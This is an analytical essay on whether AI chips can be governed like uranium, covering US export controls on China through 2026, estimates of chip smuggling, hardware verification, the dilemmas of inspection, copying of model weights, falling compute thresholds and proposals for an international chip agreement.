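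US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. The US government lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, but China then limited imports of the chip. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing speed and better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. According to the Compute Law Blog, officials would consider applications case by case for chips with a processing score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This processing limit is more than four times the one set in 2022.

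Under the new policy, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that exporters might sell up to a million chips under the rule, which would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year.

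Few of the chips reached Chinese laboratories. The US government approved sales to ten companies, but the Chinese government withheld permission for large imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong that month awaiting Chinese approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

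### Chips smuggled, rented and made at home

Smugglers have brought large numbers of restricted chips into China. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had entered the country illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power and comparable to what xAI, a leading American AI company, owned at the time. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, and CNAS had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips totalling more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about a million chips if each used roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

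These ranges are wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. In Iran, by contrast, inspectors had verified about 98 per cent of the most highly enriched uranium before the attacks of June 2025. The difference shows how poorly outsiders can estimate a stock of chips from court cases and news reports. It is weak evidence about whether inspectors could count AI chips, since none had a right to enter Chinese data centres.

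A company can also use a chip without owning it. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim observed that an AI chip, unlike a missile, is useful to someone who connects to it from another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that renting had become an easy option for companies that could not buy restricted chips. Anderljung had pointed out this gap in 2021.

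In November 2026, the US government issued a rule that treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large blocks of these chips abroad. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. These checks resemble those that Brundage and Anderljung had proposed for cloud companies, although their main concern was misuse, while the new rule mainly concerns the customer's country. Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department saw an unusually high risk that buyers would pass chips on.

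China's own production has grown more slowly than its demand. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Institute for Progress figures imply that all of China's production in 2026 would equal about 250,000 H200s. Huawei also continued to rely on foreign manufacturing after the 2020 cut-off. American officials told CSIS in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC by ordering through other companies.

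Developers have been slow to train on Chinese chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found only two models developed exclusively in China that had been trained on them. This supports Khan and his colleagues' view that advanced chips are hard to replace, at least within a few years. It doesn't show whether the controls strengthened the Chinese industry in the long run. Beijing was already investing in chips before 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology saw no sign that renewed American sales were changing Beijing's plans.

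### Denial without an agreement

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had roughly 9 per cent of the world's computing power. If 660,000 H100 equivalents were a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's, China had about 2 million out of 22 million. That is a small share for the world's second-largest economy, and the controls very probably contributed to it, since Chinese companies were willing to pay smugglers well above the normal price. But the same estimates imply that a determined country can obtain enough restricted chips to equip a leading AI company. Chinese developers also kept producing some of the best models that anyone can download.

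On this evidence, chips are partly excludable. A supplier can make them scarcer and more expensive for an entire country but cannot keep them out entirely. This partial control is more useful for staying ahead of a rival than for preventing one dangerous project. If China has half as many chips as it wants, its companies must do without some research or charge more for their services. But a treaty forbidding a particular training run would fail if a single smuggled cluster were large enough to carry it out.

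Even the 9 per cent is hard to attribute to the controls alone. The United States changed the limits so often that no version had more than a couple of years to work. For part of the period, Nvidia's legal chips were nearly as good as the forbidden ones. Later, the Chinese government itself turned chips away, and a supplier has less leverage over a customer that has decided to do without its product. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong were of no use to Chinese AI laboratories that autumn because the Chinese government, not the United States, kept them there.

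None of this tests whether rivals could use chips to verify an agreement. China never promised to limit its AI development, so there was no commitment to check. It declared no stock of chips and had strong reasons to hide any it held. The laboratory tests and customer lists in the January 2026 rule look a little like safeguards, but one government imposed them as conditions of a sale, and the tests took place before the chips left the United States. Inspectors working with a government's consent might find chips much easier to count than journalists and prosecutors have, but the country they inspect might also have spent years learning to hide chips.

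President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after the announcement of the new rule on rented chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) reported beforehand that Trump's cabinet was divided over how to respond to American chips reaching China. The summit ended without a new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

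## How well does the comparison between chips and uranium hold?

Researchers rarely compared AI chips with uranium in any detail before 2023. Hatz looked for research that uses nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The pre-2023 works in her review mostly study the 1940s or military AI, and every work she cites on controlling AI's physical inputs dates from 2023 or later.

The studies of the 1940s deal more with secret knowledge than with scarce material. According to Hatz, Katja Grace (2015) examined Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret and judged its success limited or ambiguous at best. Toby Ord (2022) concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI secrets would leak too, leaving the leading developer little time for safety work. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) came closest to addressing inputs by studying the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would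 have given an international body control of fissionable raw materials. Hatz cites them mainly for their conclusions about politics and secrecy.

Her criteria exclude passing remarks, such as Anderljung's suggestion in 2021 that controls on nuclear materials might hold lessons for compute. Her review therefore suggests that hardly anyone had worked out the comparison in detail, though some people had thought of it.

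Hatz defends nuclear analogies even where the technologies differ, because the analogies supply concepts, draw attention to past failures and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to read nuclear history. They are less helpful to a government that wants to control chips the way uranium is controlled, because whether that works depends on how similar chips and uranium are.

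### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues make the comparison in an appendix of 2024. Their diagram lines up chips with uranium, since both are hard to produce and a government might regulate either. A footnote gives a more exact version. A chip is the place where processing happens, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. Extending this to the rest of the process gives:

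| Enrichment | AI training |
|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre |
| Uranium feed | Training data |
| Separative work (SWU) | Computation (FLOP) |
| Enriched uranium | Model weights |

The time needed to enrich uranium or train a model is the work required divided by the capacity of the equipment. Iran's centrifuges could have produced one significant quantity from natural uranium in 33 days, on Holdren's low estimate of their capacity, and 1,000 A100 chips could have trained GPT-3 in 22 days. Both the centrifuges and the chips can then be used again.

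The choice between the two versions affects what inspectors should count. A register of chips tracks the dangerous material if chips are like uranium. But if chips are like centrifuges, the dangerous material is the weights, and even a perfect register of chips would not show where the weights are. Nuclear safeguards cover both the enrichment plant and its product.

### The eight tests again

| Test | Uranium | AI chips | Which does better |
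|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Necessary | Every bomb needs fissile material | Frontier training needs thousands; some narrow systems need few | Uranium |
| 2. Hard to substitute | Few alternative materials | Older chips or better algorithms can partly replace them | Uranium |
| 3. Hard to produce | Small teams have built basic centrifuges | No country makes the best chips alone | Chips |
| 4. Excludable | Mostly, though some states got round the controls | Partly; buyers can smuggle or rent | Uranium |
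| 5. Detectable | Radiation and stray particles | Power use, heat and large buildings | Uranium |
| 6. Countable | Mass indicates how many bombs are possible | FLOP are easy to define, but what they can achieve changes | Uranium |
| 7. Made by few | Four main enrichment companies | One maker of EUV machines; TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips | Chips |
| 8. Separable from harmless use | Two main uses, electricity and weapons | Uses throughout the economy | Uranium |

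Chips do better on the two tests about manufacture. Sastry and colleagues note that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chipmaking have only one. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues from these figures that the supply of advanced chips may be easier to monitor than that of fissile material. The figures slightly exaggerate the difference, because they compare a long list of general equipment with the narrowest steps in chipmaking. But Kemp found that small teams have built basic centrifuges, and no small team has built an EUV machine.

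Detection is harder for chips than for uranium. Centrifuges scatter distinctive uranium particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Chips also pass through ports without setting off radiation detectors. A large cluster uses a lot of electricity, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

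Cloud companies have more information to work with. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software used data on power, network traffic and chip activity to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. Even with honest customers, a 5 per cent error rate means that most flagged jobs will be false alarms if training is rare. If 10 jobs in 1,000 are training runs, the software will flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 other jobs.

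Engineers can make up for some of this by designing chips to report on themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that chips prove their location by answering signals from several known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives four milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the sender. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine.

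A meter built into each chip to count its operations would come closer to nuclear accounting. One proposed design would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip and take up less than 1 per cent of its area, but no working prototype exists. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. The review cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have one.

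Uranium also has far fewer legitimate uses than AI chips. Governments can supervise nuclear power stations closely without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are useful for drug research, translation, advertising and much else, so a regulator may have to look at what a user is doing to tell whether it is dangerous.

Part of the answer is to regulate only a small class of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Regulating only these chips spares people with phones and laptops, but it does not separate harmful from harmless work inside the data centre. Sastry and colleagues also accept that someone might one day train a powerful model on many linked gaming chips, though less efficiently, which could shift the boundary between regulated and unregulated chips.

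### What an inspection gives away

A country also has to let inspectors in. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection creates a dilemma. A state needs access to its rival's facilities to check compliance, but the same access may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. Suppose that *a* is the least access that would satisfy the inspecting state, and *b* is the most that the other state can safely allow. They can agree only if:

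a ≤ b

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI. Missile silos are an easy case, because satellites can see them and they have one purpose. A fermenter is much harder, because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and finding out which may expose a company's trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and visible, but the same cluster may serve customers, researchers and spies. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips were used, how they were connected and what work they were doing. From the answers, inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, or how a company trains its best models.

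Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help. Daley warns that software good enough to spot a forbidden training run could also infer secrets, perhaps years later, from the records a country hands over. The country may therefore provide less, which leaves the inspectors less certain and gives them a reason to ask for more.

How much doubt governments will tolerate is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

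Baker is more optimistic because states have accepted intrusive inspections before. Nearly all of them have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors counted warheads on opened missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' design. On Baker's rough estimates, inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. AI inspections could also start small, as the IAEA's did when its first safeguards covered only research reactors.

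This optimism depends on engineers finding a way to check what chips are doing without revealing confidential work. Covering a warhead is enough to protect its design, because inspectors only need to count warheads. A rule about training, however, applies to the computation itself, which is often what a company wants to hide. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model for verifying how someone uses software or computers.

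Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They propose installing special checking devices in data centres and building a shared facility, verified by both sides, to analyse the results confidentially. Their judgement holds even on the pessimistic assumption that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. But nobody has built such a system, and Daley considers it conjecture that one could keep secrets safe from a hostile state. The comparison between chips and uranium is weaker here than the physical resemblance suggests, because checking how chips are used is a different problem from counting them.

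### Stolen weights leave no gap in the accounts

If someone steals 25 kilograms of enriched uranium from a plant, inspectors can look for the missing material, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Training GPT-3 on a single A100 would have taken about 61 years, but the trained model fits on one portable drive.

Running the copy takes comparatively little compute. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, so a million tokens from GPT-3 require:

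2 × 174.6 billion parameters × 1 million tokens = 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP

This is 1/900,000 of the compute used to train the model. A server with enough memory to hold the model can therefore do useful work with it, even though the same server could not have trained the model in a reasonable time.

Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing model weights. Bomb designs can also be copied, but a state with a design still has to obtain fissile material and learn to build the weapon. Someone with moderate skill in machine learning can download a model and skip the expensive training.

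Developers often publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap may be larger, since developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Even with a single consumer graphics chip, people can run open models that trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

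Chip controls can therefore keep a group from training a frontier model but delay its access to similar abilities by only a few months. The delay would be longer if every company able to train such models kept the weights secret and protected them from theft. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need stronger security to stop a capable foreign state.

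Hendrycks and colleagues treat protecting weights as a separate task alongside controlling chips. They also argue that a country's power will depend partly on how many chips it has to run its AI systems. Hardware does limit the use of copied weights, since running a thousand copies takes a thousand times as much of it as running one. Chip controls can therefore restrain harms that require many copies, such as a cyber campaign against thousands of targets at once. They are much less useful against a terrorist who needs only one copy to answer a few questions about a virus.

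### What a fixed amount of compute can do

If a government had decided in 2020 to require a license for any model as capable as GPT-3, it could have set the threshold at GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. That threshold would have worked only as long as developers needed that much compute to match GPT-3's capability.

Researchers before 2023 already knew that they would soon need less. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated a halving time of nine months for image recognition. If *C* is the original requirement and *H* the halving time in months, then after *t* months a developer needs:

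C × 2^(−t/H)

The table applies both rates to GPT-3. The rates come from image recognition, so the results are only illustrative, although a 2024 estimate for language models was close to the faster rate. The times are for one server with eight A100s, assuming the chips do not improve.

| Year | Compute needed, halving every 16 months | Time on one server | Compute needed, halving every 9 months | Time on one server |
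|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 7.6 years | 3.1 × 10^23 | 7.6 years |
| 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.7 years | 4.9 × 10^22 | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 207 days | 3.1 × 10^21 | 27 days |
| 2028 | 4.9 × 10^21 | 44 days | 1.9 × 10^20 | 1.7 days |

At the faster rate, a developer in 2025 could match GPT-3 in under a month on a single server, with a hundredth of the compute that the law allowed. To keep up, the government would have to cut its limit tenfold every two and a half years, and each cut would subject more people to the law.

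Many regulators want to move the threshold in the other direction. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they still cover only a few frontier systems. Baker wants them updated so that they still cover dangerous development as it comes to need less compute. These aims can conflict, and a single threshold will not serve both for long. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold in three years. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, it falls 16-fold over the same period. A threshold that rose with the largest runs would then be 1,024 times too high to catch someone reproducing the original ability.

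Enrichment also became cheaper, since modern centrifuges need about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion did, but a bomb still required the same amount of separative work. Newer chips resemble better centrifuges because they make each unit of work cheaper. Better algorithms reduce the number of units needed, which better centrifuges cannot do. Bomb designers can also reduce the work needed by using less uranium per weapon, but physics limits how little they can use, while nobody knows how little compute a given AI ability might eventually need.

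Finished models are also getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites other research that found annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Prices also reflect hardware costs and profit margins, so they don't directly measure compute. But if running a model of a given ability takes less computation each year, someone with a fixed number of smuggled chips can run more copies.

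A stockpile of old chips becomes more useful every year to a group that wants one particular dangerous ability, because algorithms improve. Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile advanced chips because newer ones soon overtake them, so suppliers keep their leverage. That is true for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but not for a group whose goal stays fixed.

Compute controls can still be useful, because the developers with the most compute can also use the better algorithms and will usually reach new abilities first. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls may delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it, and that governments should use the delay to prepare defences. Nuclear controls have aimed for more than delay, and a country still needed fissile material to build a bomb in 2026, as it did in 1970.

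### The case for an agreement on chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the recipient, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would inspect data centres and make sure nobody secretly resold discarded chips. Cameras designed to reveal tampering, which nuclear inspectors already use, could confirm that the declared chips were still there.

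They argue that compute determines a model's ability as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between training compute and benchmark results. A correlation that strong shows that compute is a good predictor of which models perform best. It does not show that a given ability will always take the same amount of compute, which a permanent limit would require.

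"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes chip controls only to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. It predicts that the great powers will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them overwhelming power, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A worldwide licensing system could make it much harder for a terrorist group to gather thousands of chips, but it would do little to restrain a country that already has millions.

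Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from supplying nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to it. Under the chip agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The agreement would need the support of only a few producers, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They could begin with a register of chips, then add random audits and on-chip security features, and eventually refuse to supply countries that did not join.

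The arithmetic of auditing favours this plan. If 1 per cent of registered chips are missing and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

Inspectors would have to check many more chips to find a smaller diversion. If 10,000 chips were missing from a world total of 22 million, the same confidence would take about 6,600 checks. Neither audit would find chips that had never been on the register.

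Belfield recognised that the case would weaken if algorithms became much more efficient or if developers could train well across many sites. Algorithms have continued to become more efficient. He also wrote in 2024 that smuggling seemed relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's computing power. Smuggling on that scale is a reason to introduce a register of chips, since no one has had to account for them after their sale. However, a register would come too late for the chips already in China.

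He expected the agreement to begin without China. China's absence would make the agreement easier to negotiate but less like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Soviet Union helped to create. But unlike the export controls, the agreement would offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips by accepting safeguards.

Stewart (2023), whom Hatz lists among critics of nuclear models for AI, emphasises that AI is digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Sastry and colleagues report his further point that nuclear controls developed over decades, usually in response to crises, and left a patchwork of rules. They accept this history but draw the opposite lesson, that governments should set up controls on compute before powerful weights become widely available, because the weights cannot be recalled afterwards. Iraq's nearly successful bomb programme gave states a reason to strengthen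 nuclear inspections in the 1990s, but an AI agreement would still have to find the same political support without a comparable scare.

Other critics worry about the power such controls would give governments. A government that decided who could have compute would control a resource much of the economy needs, and might use that control against political opponents. Sastry and colleagues also list concentration of power among the main risks, and recommend legal safeguards and an exemption for small-scale computing.

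Falling compute requirements make that exemption harder to keep. While a dangerous ability requires thousands of data-centre chips, a government can watch a few factories and several hundred large buildings. If the same ability later needs only a few gaming computers, the government would have to monitor private homes, much as the police do in Bostrom's world of easy nuclear bombs. Sastry and colleagues would not go nearly that far. They accept that some risky abilities will eventually be possible on hardware nobody should try to govern, and want society to use its larger, regulated computers to build defences before then.
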